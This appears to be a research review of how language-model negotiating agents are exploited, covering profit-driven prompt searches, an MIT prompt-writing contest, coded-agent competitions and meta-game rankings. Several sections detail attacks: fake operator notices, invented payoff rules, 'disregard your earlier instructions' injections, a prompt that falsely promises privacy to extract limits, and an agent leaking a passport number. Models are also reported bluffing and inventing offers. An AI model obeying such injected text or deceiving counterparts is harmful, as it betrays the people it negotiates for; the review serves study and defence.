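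The clearest example of a mistake comes from a bilateral trade cluster in which the buyer asks for the seller's limit. The buyer offers $28 for the chip rental, promises to close at once and asks for the lowest price the seller would take. It then offers $40, which it describes as the seller's cost, so the seller had probably revealed the figure. Next it asks whether the seller can go lower. The seller's mistake is revealing its limit, because a buyer who knows it has no reason to offer more than $40, and at that price the buyer gets the whole joint gain.

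In the benchmark from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods. Depending on the model, they made the mistake of telling the other side the person's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, and 16 of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

Liu also measured how much a model loses by disclosing its limit, using an added sentence in the model's first message that stated the limit. The scripted counterpart then offers exactly that limit and refuses to move. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available, two models each lost about 0.3 in episodes that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence. That is close to a worst case, because the script always exploits a disclosed limit. Language models often don't use such information. In a study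 by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, informed sellers conceded to buyers who knew less. Searching for profitable prompts is a way to find a counterpart that does use it.

Some of the hard bargaining involves bluffing. In project funding, the counterpart claims it can contribute no more than 20 and later raises this to 40. In the auction, it suggests that both bidders stay around 15 and then bids 20. This earns it 10, instead of the average of 7.5 it would get if both bid 15, and leaves the target with nothing. These statements are false, but they are about the counterpart's own plans and limits, and the rules of the game do not contradict them.

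The cheaper supplier in the trade game is made up, since the game has only two players. Language models also bluff without any search. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, made up alternative offers when bargaining. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived their opponents by default. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages more deceptive but did not help it win more often.

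Miceli-Barone and colleagues reached a similar result with a judge model that scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. Sellers and buyers who knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they misled the other side but did not often lie outright. The other side was slightly too trusting, but the misleading claims brought no better deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an opening price works better than a lie because it makes no claim that the other side could doubt. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also found that opening offers heavily determined the final agreements. Their agents accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably use that knowledge to get better deals.

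Lying is not automatically profitable. A search that scores strategies only on profit discards the bluffs that earn nothing, which may be why the bluffs in the appendix look more effective than the ones models produce unprompted.

### False statements about the game

In one message from the 100-point game, the counterpart claims that a player's payoff is the total minus that player's share. Under this invented formula, a target offered 25 points would earn 75, but under the real rules it would lose 5. The target mistakenly recomputes its payoff with its opponent's formula, even though its own instructions contain the correct one. In another version, the counterpart claims that the names on the two shares have been swapped, so the target would receive 95 points instead of 5.

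Similar claims appear in other games, sometimes inside a fake notice. One auction message states that the system resets any bid above 3 to zero. If the target believes this, it bids 0 or 1, and the counterpart wins an item worth 30 for almost nothing. In project funding, one message claims that the system reliably records only the first payment, so the target should pay nearly everything at once. Another suggests that the system returns any money above the threshold, which makes overpaying look free.

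The target model cannot look at the game itself, whereas a person dividing 100 coins could see which pile was larger. It has only text, in which the true rule and the false one appear a few paragraphs apart in similar language. An invented software fault is also plausible because such faults do happen in simulated games.

Huang and colleagues found that seller models held firm on price against extreme anchors, strategic concessions and appeals to authority, and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. These models accepted the same low prices when the buyer cited an invented constraint, such as a treaty that capped the price. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have learned from their training data how to answer standard bargaining moves, but not how to answer claims that no human would believe.

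This seems to conflict with the clusters that include anchoring and fake authority. But the two studies tested different targets, and Huang and colleagues don't give a success rate for each tactic. They also tried each idea roughly as a model first wrote it, while the profit-driven search rewrote its prompts for five rounds against one target. An anchor that fails in its first version may work once the search has found the right number and timing.

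### Fake authority

In one project-funding cluster, the counterpart presents its message as a command from the system running the test. It orders the target to commit the full 100 at once and adds that the counterpart will pay nothing. A target that obeys mistakes its opponent's text for an instruction from its operator, and loses 30. GPT-OSS-120B lost at least that much every time, although Wang and colleagues do not say which message produced that result.

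The authority that the messages impersonate varies with the game. In bilateral trade, it may be a procurement office whose approved price range is entirely below the seller's cost. In the 100-point game, it may be an evaluator who rewards quick agreement and has already chosen a default split. Several of these messages threaten audits or failed tests, and some limit the target to a reply of one word or number, which leaves it little room to bargain.

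### Does the search rely on prompt injection?

The appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper casts doubt on their claim that their counterparts rely mainly on negotiation tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints, rather than on jailbreaks or prompt injection. Ten of the 21 clusters, spread across all four games, involve an impersonated authority or test system. In each game, one cluster has a label that mentions injection or hijacked instructions. In six of the printed examples, the counterpart tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions, goals or pricing habits, which is the standard form of prompt injection.

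The claim holds for jailbreaks in the strict sense, since none of the messages is an attempt to extract forbidden content. It could also hold for injection if most of the messages are in the hard-bargaining clusters, but nobody can check this without the cluster sizes.

The offers in the printed examples are indirect evidence of which tactics earned the money. In the 100-point game, GPT-OSS-120B accepted a 95/5 split every time, and that split appears only in the description of the cluster with pseudo-technical claims such as the swapped names. Against MiniMax-M2.5, the counterpart averaged 57.85, almost exactly the 58 earned by an 88/12 split, which is the default in the fake evaluator's message. Against Kimi-K2, the average was 42.40, within the range of the hard-bargaining menu, whose three splits would earn 40, 43 and 46. If these matches are more than coincidence, the false claims and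 fake notices caused the large losses in this game, and hard bargaining caused a small one.

The bilateral trade results suggest the opposite. In one hard-bargaining cluster, the buyer who treats the deal as nearly closed offers $34 and then $39, close to the average prices at which GLM-4.6 ($34.75) and Kimi-K2 ($39.50) sold. The price in the printed fake notices is $12 or $18, and only GPT-OSS-120B sold at an average near those prices. But its $19.74 average would also fit the buyer who opens at $20 and claims to have a cheaper supplier, so the price does not show which tactic worked.

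Liu's benchmark measures tactics separately by giving each situation seven versions that differ only in the counterpart's tactic. One version is a cooperative baseline. A model succeeds if it reaches a deal within the person's limits, or walks away when no such deal exists, without exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. The table shows the change from the cooperative version in percentage points, averaged over the 17 models.

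| Counterpart's tactic | Success rate | Episodes with a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a message | −12 | +16 |
| Refusing to move | −9 | +3 |
| Extreme opening, slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Asking for private facts or the limit | −3 | +4 |
| False deadline | 0 | +1 |
| Invented legal or policy cap | +1 | 0 |

Injection did the most harm on average, but not to every model. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most successful model, succeeded in 82% of cooperative episodes, 63% of those with an injected instruction and 56% of those in which the counterpart refused to move. Some of the injected instructions asked for identity details such as a passport number, so a breach may be a leak of personal information rather than a bad price.

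The same caution applies to the last two rows. A model that believes a false deadline or an invented cap may settle for less than it could have had, but Liu's success rate still counts the deal as a success if it falls within the person's limits. The table shows that these tactics rarely caused a breach, but not whether they led to worse deals within those limits.

### Outside the laboratory

A message telling the target that it is in a test has an advantage in a laboratory, because the target really is in a test and only the message's rules are invented. In a real purchase the claim would be false and probably less convincing. Other disguises carry over to real purchases more easily. In one of Liu's episodes, the counterpart presented a request as an automated compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B handed over the customer's address and passport number. MIT Sloan reports that in a competition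 between human prompt writers, one agent used injection to seek its opponents' private information and was among the best at claiming value.

An owner can also defend against injection fairly directly, by telling the model never to take orders from the other side. Liu gave one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of its duties that included this rule, and the share of injected instructions it followed fell from 57% to 20%. Repeat runs without the checklist gave 46% and 47%, so the true drop is probably smaller, though still large. The model's overall success rate stayed at 30%, because it kept revealing its client's limit and other secrets.

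False claims about how a payoff is calculated should mostly disappear in commerce, because a firm's accounting software calculates the profit on a sale regardless of what the buyer writes. But a seller's agent may have to rely on the buyer for facts missing from its own records, such as a legal cap, a fault in the buyer's payment system or the purpose of an order. Huang and colleagues cite a case reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which journalists persuaded an AI system running a vending machine to give away snacks and make deals at a loss. They showed it fabricated official documents and claimed that they needed a PlayStation for marketing. The operator could not have checked any of this against its own price list.

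Hard bargaining does not depend on such a gap in the target's knowledge, and it is also the most difficult tactic to remove. When Wang and colleagues gave the targets warnings drawn from their worst episodes, every target's average in the 100-point game rose above zero, but only to between 1.55 and 9.30, well below the 20 that an even split would give. Failed deals may explain part of the shortfall, but Qwen3-32B averaged exactly 5 with no reported variation, which suggests that it accepted a 65/35 split every time. The warnings stopped it from accepting losing deals, but the counterpart still took most of the surplus.

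Ordinary sellers can achieve much the same result without any search. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the seller's first price was always above the buyer's limit. As buyers, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually negotiated diligently but still ended up with almost none of the available gain. The benchmark also gives a score of zero for any price above the limit, so a zero can mean either that the buyer gave away all the gain or that it made a losing deal.

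In Anthropic's field experiment *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, some of whom told their agents to negotiate hard or start with a very low offer. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and Anthropic found no significant effect after adjusting for this. Unlike the strategies found by automated search, these agents' short instructions had not been optimised. Sellers could also turn to other buyers, and one lab-grown ruby sold for $65 because several agents bid for it. In the bilateral trade game, a seller has one buyer and ten turns, so a low offer meets no competition.

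## What do competitions between human prompt writers find?

Competitions collect strategies from people, who bring their own knowledge of haggling, language models, or both, whereas an automated search relies on a language model to think up strategies. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 2025, with 278 entrants. About 31% of them had considerable or extensive negotiation experience, and 19% had no background in computer science.

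### One prompt for every negotiation

Each entrant wrote a prompt that had to work in any role and any scenario. Entrants first practised in an online sandbox, where they could test their own prompts against each other on the sale of a used lamp. They then submitted a prompt to a preliminary round without knowing the scenario, which was a negotiation over the price of a used table. After seeing their results, they had five days to revise their prompts in a sandbox that now included a flat rental with several terms. The final round consisted of a chair sale, a flat rental and a job contract, which the sandbox had not included.

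Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. The 254 agents in the preliminary round therefore held 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations over the sale of a table. The 197 agents in the final held 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations in each of three scenarios, for a total of 180,098 across both rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues count 451 agents by adding the two rounds together, although 173 people entered both. An early version of their paper gave 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations.

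GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played every agent. It cost less than a dollar for a thousand chair sales and followed detailed prompts closely. The organisers set the model's randomness low so that differences in results would come mainly from the prompts.

The entrant's prompt came at the end of a longer set of instructions. These first told the model to forget everything it had learned about negotiation and to base its behaviour entirely on the advice that followed, then gave the agent's role and the details of the scenario. In pilot tests, the opening instruction made agents follow their prompts more faithfully. It may also have removed any caution the model had about disclosing its limit, unless the entrant's prompt restored it.

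### Failed negotiations and the four scores

The organisers judged agents on four criteria:

- Value claimed is the agent's own gain. In the chair sale, a furniture store sold similar chairs for $120 and would buy the seller's chair for $40. A price of $90 gave the seller $50 and the buyer $30, and a failed negotiation gave both nothing. In the rental and the job contract, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it got 500 if there was no deal.
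- Value created is the two sides' points added together, in the scenarios with several terms.
- Subjective value is the counterpart's satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship. The counterpart's model filled in a standard questionnaire for this.
- Efficiency is the number of messages, with fewer being better.

Whether the agents reached a deal had a large effect on the first three criteria. Depending on the scenario, 25% to 37% of negotiations failed, although both sides could have gained from a deal.

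The value agents created depended almost entirely on how often they reached a deal. In the job scenario, a deal brought the two sides about 4,290 points in total, with a typical variation of only 87, while a failed negotiation brought them 1,000. Based on those figures, the agent with the lowest deal rate, 44%, would create about 2,450 points on average, and the agent with the highest, 84%, would create about 3,760. The actual lowest and highest averages were 2,457 and 3,772, so agents hardly differed in how well they traded one term against another.

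Satisfaction followed the same pattern. After a chair sale that ended in a deal, counterparts gave a score of about 5.7 with very little variation, even though prices varied a lot. After a failed sale, the average works out at about 3.4. A counterpart that gave up its entire surplus probably rated the conversation about as highly as one that split the difference, so this score is a poor way to detect exploitation. To check the questionnaire against people, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model rate transcripts from human negotiators' points of view. Its scores correlated with the negotiators' own at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

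Some agents in the table sale must have accepted prices worse than their outside option. Each side gained $50 per deal on average, so the two sides' gains must add up to about $100. If every price had been acceptable to both sides, each gain would have been between $0 and $100, and the standard deviation could not have exceeded $50, but it was $63. We can't tell from this how many agents accepted such prices, since a few absurd prices could have the same effect as many small losses.

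### Warmth and dominance

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own needs. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

The main analysis is a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each rating while the other stays the same:

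$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{warmth}_i + \beta_2 \, \text{dominance}_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here Y is what agent i earned in negotiation j, and ε is everything the two ratings do not explain. The researchers ran the regression once on all negotiations and once on only those that ended in a deal. The table shows the estimated effect of 50 extra points of warmth or dominance, with parentheses around estimates too small to distinguish from chance.

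| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table sale | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Chair sale | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Flat rental | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

Warm agents earned more overall in all four scenarios because fewer of their negotiations failed, although in three scenarios they earned less per deal. In the rental, a failure earned 500 points and a deal averaged about 2,700. Agents that were 50 points warmer made about 12 more deals per hundred negotiations, which adds roughly 260 points per negotiation. They also earned about 90 points less per deal, or about 60 less per negotiation once failures are included. The net gain of around 200 is close to the 226 in the table.

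The effect of dominance is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. When they reached a deal, dominant agents clearly took more in the chair sale and the job contract, but not in the table sale or the rental. Part of the effect may also come from which deals they made, because the regression only includes negotiations that ended in a deal. An agent that refuses any chair price that gives it less than $50 will look good in every deal it makes, since the regression leaves out the negotiations it lost by refusing $45.

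Both effects are small next to the differences between agents. In the chair sale, the best agent averaged $49.13 and the worst $9.80, while raising warmth from 0 to 100 was worth only about $6. Entrants chose their own prompts, so the warmer prompts may also have contained other useful instructions.

An agent's tone is also hard to separate from its prices. An agent called The Art of the Deal, rated 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance, had orders to lie, threaten and make extreme demands. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) attributes its many failed negotiations to other agents walking away from its tactics. In the one conversation that the researchers printed, it refused to sell a chair for less than $140. The buyer could get a similar chair from the store for $120, so it should have refused $140 even from a polite seller. A cleaner test would have agents make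 the same offers in different tones.

A warm agent can also be exploitative. Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to open with an extreme offer, build rapport, find out what the other side wanted and what its alternatives were, and use whatever it learned. In the printed example, it asked $150 for the chair, and the buyer replied that the store sold a similar one for $120. After several friendly rounds, the buyer paid $126 and got a small cushion as a bonus, which the contest scored as a losing deal for the buyer. The seller told no obvious lie and issued no fake notice. The buyer seems to have anchored on the $150 and lost sight of the store's price.

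Negotiators earn more against a warmer target. In the rental, each extra point of warmth raised an agent's own earnings by about 4.5 points and its counterpart's by 6.5. In the table sale, it raised the agent's earnings by 12 cents and its counterpart's by 27 cents.

The findings on the agents' wording are less consistent. The early version of the paper reported that dominant agents asked more direct questions and hedged less, but in the later regressions, warm agents asked more questions and dominant agents hedged slightly more.

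### The two notable prompts

The overall winner, NegoMate, had a prompt that made the agent plan before it spoke. The agent wrote out its role, its objectives in order of importance and other details of the negotiation, then summarised a strategy with an opening stance, a target and a bottom line. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The prompt also had safeguards to stop counterparts from reading the plan and told the agent never to name a price first.

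NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterpart satisfaction and third in value created. According to the early version of the paper, it closed 81% of its negotiations, well above the average of about two-thirds. Satisfaction and value created depend heavily on the deal rate, so its high rankings on both are partly a result of closing so many deals.

In one published chair sale, NegoMate's plan set a minimum price of $100, although its outside option was only $40. It sold the chair for exactly $100, taking $60 of the $80 available. Writing down a minimum far above its real limit may have kept it from conceding. The agent still made mistakes, at one point accepting an offer of $100 when the buyer had already gone down to $90. Planning would probably help less today, because many newer models reason before they answer without being told to.

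The other notable prompt, Inject+Voss, combines prompt injection with a technique from the negotiation expert Chris Voss. The agent asks for an offer on every term. It then sends a fixed message that falsely assures the counterpart of privacy and asks it to list the offers it would make next, including its best and final one. If the counterpart complies, the agent accepts the final offer. If not, the agent responds to every offer by asking how it could possibly do that, and accepts only an offer the counterpart has made five times in a row.

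In the printed example, a buyer offered $100 for the chair, then disclosed that it would go to $110 and finally to $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120 and took the entire surplus. An automatic check that blocks losing deals would not have stopped this sale, because the buyer paid exactly what the store would have charged. To prevent it, the buyer would have to keep its limit private or refuse deals that leave it with almost no surplus.

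*How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* explains how Pungas developed the prompt. He is chief information officer at Pactum, which supplies Walmart's negotiating agents, and the article appears on its website. By his account, he learned by trial and error that models would reveal their position when asked to repeat their offers, and then seemed to treat what they had disclosed as binding. He also noticed that many negotiations failed because the agents never discussed some of the terms, which would explain why his prompt asks about each one.

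Pungas reports that he also succeeded by proposing gradually worse terms and adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going until the other agent reached its minimum. He failed when he tried to convince agents that they had already offered a better price or to trigger their safety training. He gives no success rates, so these are one skilled entrant's impressions.

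The sources disagree about whether Inject+Voss claimed the most value. Pungas writes that he won that category, and the early version of the paper also ranks his agent first, but the later version ranks it second. The early version places it in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction, probably because many of its negotiations failed. An agent that took the whole $80 in just over half of its chair sales would average more than $40, far above the field's average of $27.64, but would still leave its counterparts among the least satisfied.

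### Beating a field and beating one target

The contest scored each prompt by its average result against all the others:

$$S(\phi) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j} s(\phi, \pi_j)$$

Here N is the number of agents and s(φ, π_j) is what prompt φ earned against opponent j. The winner is the submitted prompt with the highest average. A best response to one target maximises only one term of this sum.

The strategy that wins a contest on average score can differ from the one that best exploits particular buyers. Suppose two sellers each have a chair that is worth $40 to them. One demands $110 and never moves, earning $70 from buyers who give in and nothing from those who walk away. The other settles at $80 with everyone and earns $40 each time. If 60% of buyers give in, the first seller averages $42 and wins the contest. If only 50% do, it averages $35 and loses. The buyers who give in are equally exploitable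 in both cases, and demanding $110 is the better strategy against each of them.

The result on warmth therefore comes from a competition in which about a third of negotiations failed. An automated search against one target faces a different problem, because it can learn how far that target will go before walking away. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports a related limit suggested by Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay in the negotiation however the other behaves.

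Among the 157 entrants whose prompts the researchers could compare, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the preliminary results came out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. According to their regressions, dropping warmth was a mistake for most entrants. Each entrant was preparing for opponents who were also changing their prompts, whereas the profit-driven search had a fixed target.

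Rankings became stable after about 200 negotiations per agent, so luck had little effect on the top places. The rankings still depend on who entered, because all the negotiations were against the same set of opponents. A different mix of entrants could have produced a different winner.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their results with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which "nice" computer programs did well in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The comparison is loose because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times in a row, so they could reward cooperation or punish betrayal. The MIT agents did not remember earlier negotiations, so warmth could help them only within a single conversation.

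The contest did resemble a search against a single target in one respect, because all the opponents were GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. A trick that worked on the model in general would therefore work on much of the field, and Inject+Voss appears to use such a trick. The contest cannot show whether the trick works on other models, but anyone with the prompts could rerun the tournament on a newer one.

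### Finding each agent's worst opponent

Vaccaro and colleagues promised to publish all the transcripts, results and prompts once a journal accepted their paper. According to MIT Sloan, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has now published the paper. With the data, researchers could study how exploitable each agent was, as well as how well it did on average.

One way to find exploitative strategies in the results is to arrange them in a grid, with a row for each counterpart and a column for each target. The contest ranks the rows by their averages. In each column, the largest counterpart gain shows which prompt did best against that target and gives a rough lower bound on what a best response would earn. The smallest target gain shows which prompt harmed the target most, and this may be a different prompt.

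The main difficulty is that each pair of agents negotiated only once for each role in each scenario, so an opponent can appear to specialize in beating a target just by chance. If a target accepts a losing deal in 1% of negotiations, whoever the opponent is, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 196 opponents gets such a deal. Running new episodes addressed the same problem in the automated search.

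A researcher could partly solve this with the existing data by picking each target's worst opponent from the chair sale and the rental, then measuring the damage in the job contract, which played no part in the choice. A researcher who had the prompts could also replay the five most profitable counterparts against each target, with 20 runs per pairing. That would take 19,700 chair sales and cost less than $20 at the prices the organisers paid.

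If Inject+Voss or a similar prompt came top in most columns, the weakness would probably be in GPT-4o-mini itself. If the worst opponent varied by target, the weaknesses would probably come from the entrants' instructions, and rewriting those might be enough to fix them.

These figures would still understate how exploitable the agents were. Entrants wrote prompts to do well against unknown opponents on four criteria, and three of those criteria gave them no reason to look for the most profitable attack on a particular target. But the contest's most damaging opponents would be a good starting pool for an automated search, which could then adapt them to one target.

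### Contests between coded agents

A similar contest for hand-coded programs, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), has run since 2010. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition with 42 teams and two leagues, both played as round robins. In the first league, one agent bargains with several opponents in turn, and its payoff depends on the combination of deals it makes. A job hunter, for example, talks to several employers but benefits only from the best offer. In the second, agents run factories in a simulated supply chain, buying materials and selling products for profit.

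The programs exchange structured offers instead of free text. Flattery and fake notices don't work on them, so a counterpart can exploit a program only through the content and timing of the counterpart's offers. The organisers also publish every agent's code, so anyone can run a target thousands of times and search for a best response, without most of the uncertainty that comes from a language model's choice of words.

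For the second year in a row, the winners in the supply-chain league relied more on rules of thumb for their market than on complex models of their opponents. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that in volatile markets, robustness and cost control often work better than such models. The scoring may also help explain the result, because scores are averaged over many opponents and a detailed model of one improves only a small part of the average.

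From 2020 to 2024, every finalist in ANAC's supply-chain league could beat the previous year's winner. In 2025, in one of the league's two tracks, the 2024 winner scored 1.0915, ahead of the best new agents, which scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. The gaps are tiny, so the new agents may have been close to the best that a program could do against that field.

ANAC has archived the results of its 2026 edition and plans to hold the next one in Kyoto in August 2027, with the same leagues. Agents in its *Automated Negotiation League* now bargain with one opponent and earn points both for the deal and for how well they deceive that opponent.

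## Can one stubborn, hand-written strategy beat a strong model?

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test platform called NegotiationArena and found that GPT-4 could earn about 20% more against a copy of itself when a single line in its prompt told it to beg and fake desperation. Telling it to insult its opponent helped less clearly. When two copies split $100, the insulting one won 82% of the games that did not end in a tie, but it averaged only about $49 because some games ended without a deal.

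In 2025, Smithline and colleagues tested something simpler than a persona: a fixed rule that makes one bad offer and repeats it.

### Dividing items with private values

In the game, two agents divide a set of items that they value differently. Each agent knows only its own values and has an outside option. Discounting makes an agreement worth less the later it is reached.

Suppose the set is three books, two hats and a ball, and one agent values each book at 20, each hat at 10 and the ball at 20. The whole set is worth 100 to this agent, and its outside option is worth 45. If the other side mostly wants the ball, the agent can take the three books, worth 60 to it, and both sides do well. If the other side offers a single hat, the agent would get 10, which is 35 less than it gets by walking away. Judging an offer is harder here than in the 100-point game, where a model only has to compare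 its share with 30. Here the model must work out which items it would receive, add up their values and compare the total with its outside option.

Nine of the entrants were language-model agents, each a model with a particular prompt, and some prompts gave more strategic guidance than others. They negotiated against one another, some simple rule-based strategies, and two policies trained by trial and error through reinforcement learning. One rule-based strategy, called Tough, offers the other side the one item Tough values least and never changes the offer. Another walks away at once and takes its outside option.

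Because values are private, Tough can't take the target's values into account when it makes its offer. The item Tough values least may be worth a lot to the target, and then accepting is sensible. In the example, the target should leave early instead of accepting the hat. Before there is evidence that the opponent is Tough, though, the target may reasonably test the offer with a counterproposal. If delay also shrinks the outside option by 10% a round, the target gets 40.5 by leaving after one wasted round and about 33 after three, which is still more than three times the value of the hat.

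### Ranking strategies with an empirical meta-game

Smithline and colleagues ranked the entrants with an empirical meta-game, in which each player only chooses a strategy from a list and receives the average payoff that strategy earned in actual play against the other player's choice. Li and Wellman (2024) set out the procedure for comparing training methods in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Wellman also co-wrote the bargaining study.

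First, every strategy plays every other strategy, and a copy of itself, many times. In Li and Wellman's version, a random draw assigns the roles so that no strategy benefits from always going first. The average payoffs then go into a table.

Here is a small invented table based on the 100-point game, where walking away at once is worth 30. Firm asks for 60, settles for 50 and leaves if the offer is absurd. Soft accepts whatever the other side insists on. Tough demands 95 and never moves. Two Toughs argue until time runs out, and the delay cuts what each gets from 30 to 20.

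| Strategy | Against Firm | Against Soft | Against Tough | Plain average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50 | 60 | 30 | 46.7 | 0 |
| Soft | 40 | 50 | 5 | 31.7 | 10 |
| Tough | 30 | 95 | 20 | 48.3 | 20 |

The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium of the table. Soft earns less than Firm against every opponent, so nobody should send Soft. Without Soft to exploit, Tough also earns less than Firm against both remaining opponents, so the equilibrium is for everyone to send Firm. In larger tables, the equilibrium is often a mixture of several strategies, all of which earn the same amount against that mixture.

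In symbols, a strategy's regret, its shortfall against that equilibrium, is:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \sigma^{*}) - u(\pi, \sigma^{*}), \qquad u(\pi, \sigma^{*}) = \sum_{\pi'} \sigma^{*}(\pi')\, u(\pi, \pi')$$

Here σ* is the equilibrium mixture, σ*(π′) is the share of strategy π′ in it, and u(π, π′) is the table entry for π against π′. In the example, the mixture is all Firm. Tough earns 30 against Firm, while Firm earns 50 against itself, so Tough's regret is 20.

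Tough ranks first by plain average because one in three of its opponents is Soft. Li and Wellman question equal weights because opponents are not equally relevant, and a rational player would rarely send an obviously flawed strategy. They add in a footnote that anyone who expects a particular kind of flawed opponent should measure regret against a mixture that reflects that expectation.

A table can have more than one equilibrium, and regret depends on which one the researcher uses. Suppose a fourth strategy walks away at once. It earns 30 against everyone, so its regret against Firm is 20, the same as Tough's. But every strategy also earns 30 against an opponent who leaves immediately, so everyone walking away is a second equilibrium, against which every strategy has a regret of 0. Li and Wellman use the equilibrium with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight across strategies as evenly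 as possible and so favors strategies that cope with a variety of rational opponents. That rule can't choose between the two equilibria in this example, because each puts all its weight on one strategy.

The table entries are estimates from a limited number of games, and a small error in one entry can shift the equilibrium and change every regret. Smithline and colleagues therefore use bootstrapping, which generally means drawing recorded results at random, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then rebuilding the table and solving it again. The spread of the regrets over many rounds shows how far chance could have moved them.

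Finally, a best-response graph has an arrow from each strategy to the strategy that earns the most against it. In the example, the arrows from Firm and Tough lead to Firm, and the arrow from Soft leads to Tough. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which uses the same kind of meta-game, also scores the runners-up by dividing a strategy's payoff against an opponent by the best payoff any strategy got against that opponent. Against Soft, Firm would score 60/95, or 0.63.

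### A poor strategy that beats Claude

In the real tournament, Tough was nearly the worst strategy, with a regret of about 49.5, but it was an effective best response to the agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. On about half of their turns against Tough, two of those agents accepted an offer worth less than their outside option. Accepting ends the negotiation, so these two agents took two turns or fewer per negotiation on average.

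Smithline and colleagues report that Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini models as well as in Claude. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o did best on regret. They also had the best combination of welfare (the total value the two sides got) and fairness, measured by envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would rather have the other's share.

The two results for Tough are compatible because regret weights each opponent by its share of the equilibrium. In the invented table, Soft is not part of the equilibrium, so Tough's 95 against Soft does not affect its regret. But a buyer who knows that the seller runs on a Soft-like model faces Soft every time, and should send Tough regardless of its ranking.

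The ranking also doesn't reflect Soft's weakness against Tough. Soft has a regret of 10, half of Tough's, and all of it comes from settling for 40 against Firm. The figure leaves out the 25 points that Soft loses against Tough compared with walking away. Flawed opponents get little weight because rational players seldom send them, but a rational player who expected to face Soft would send Tough, which is a flawed choice only against the whole field.

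High regret is also ambiguous. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* notes that it may come from an inability to cooperate or from susceptibility to exploitation. Tough's regret in the invented table comes from an inability to cooperate, because it misses deals that would have benefited both sides. Nobody can exploit it by getting it to accept a bad deal. An owner choosing a negotiator needs to know which problem a model has, and the individual rows and columns are more useful for that than the summary figure.

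A test like this takes little compute. Adding Tough to a tournament with nine language-model agents means nine extra pairings against models, and Tough itself needs no model, prompt or search. A profit-driven search has to try dozens of prompts on each target. Playing against Tough doesn't test how a model handles false claims or fake notices, but a target that fails against it has a serious problem that the owner can fix before running a more elaborate test.

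### Miscounting and splitting the difference

In one transcript, the model miscounts its own holdings, which is a direct clue about the cause. In the example with books and hats, the model might misread Tough's offer of one hat as a proposal that the model give up one hat and keep everything else. It would then value the deal at 90, well above its outside option of 45, and accept, but it would receive only 10. The model would compare the deal with its outside option correctly but use the wrong value. An automatic check would prevent this only if it calculated the value from the offer itself, because a check on the model's own summary would repeat the error.

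Older models made similar mistakes. In one game that Bianchi and colleagues examined, GPT-3.5 had money to divide and offered Claude 2.1 $30 in exchange for $10. Claude had no money, but it accepted and called the trade fair. In another game, GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5, which had no money, suggested that both sides contribute $50. GPT-4 explained the error twice, but each time it also raised its offer, first to $60 and then to $70. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such confusion deliberately. Their platform already required agents to restate their resources and goals in every message to reduce such errors.

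Tough doesn't confuse anyone on purpose, so a second weakness may matter more in other cases. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's next price tended to lie near the midpoint between the last two prices on the table. This works tolerably when both sides do it. Against a counterpart that stays at a price *a*, a negotiator that starts at *p*₀ and always goes to the midpoint reaches, after *k* concessions,

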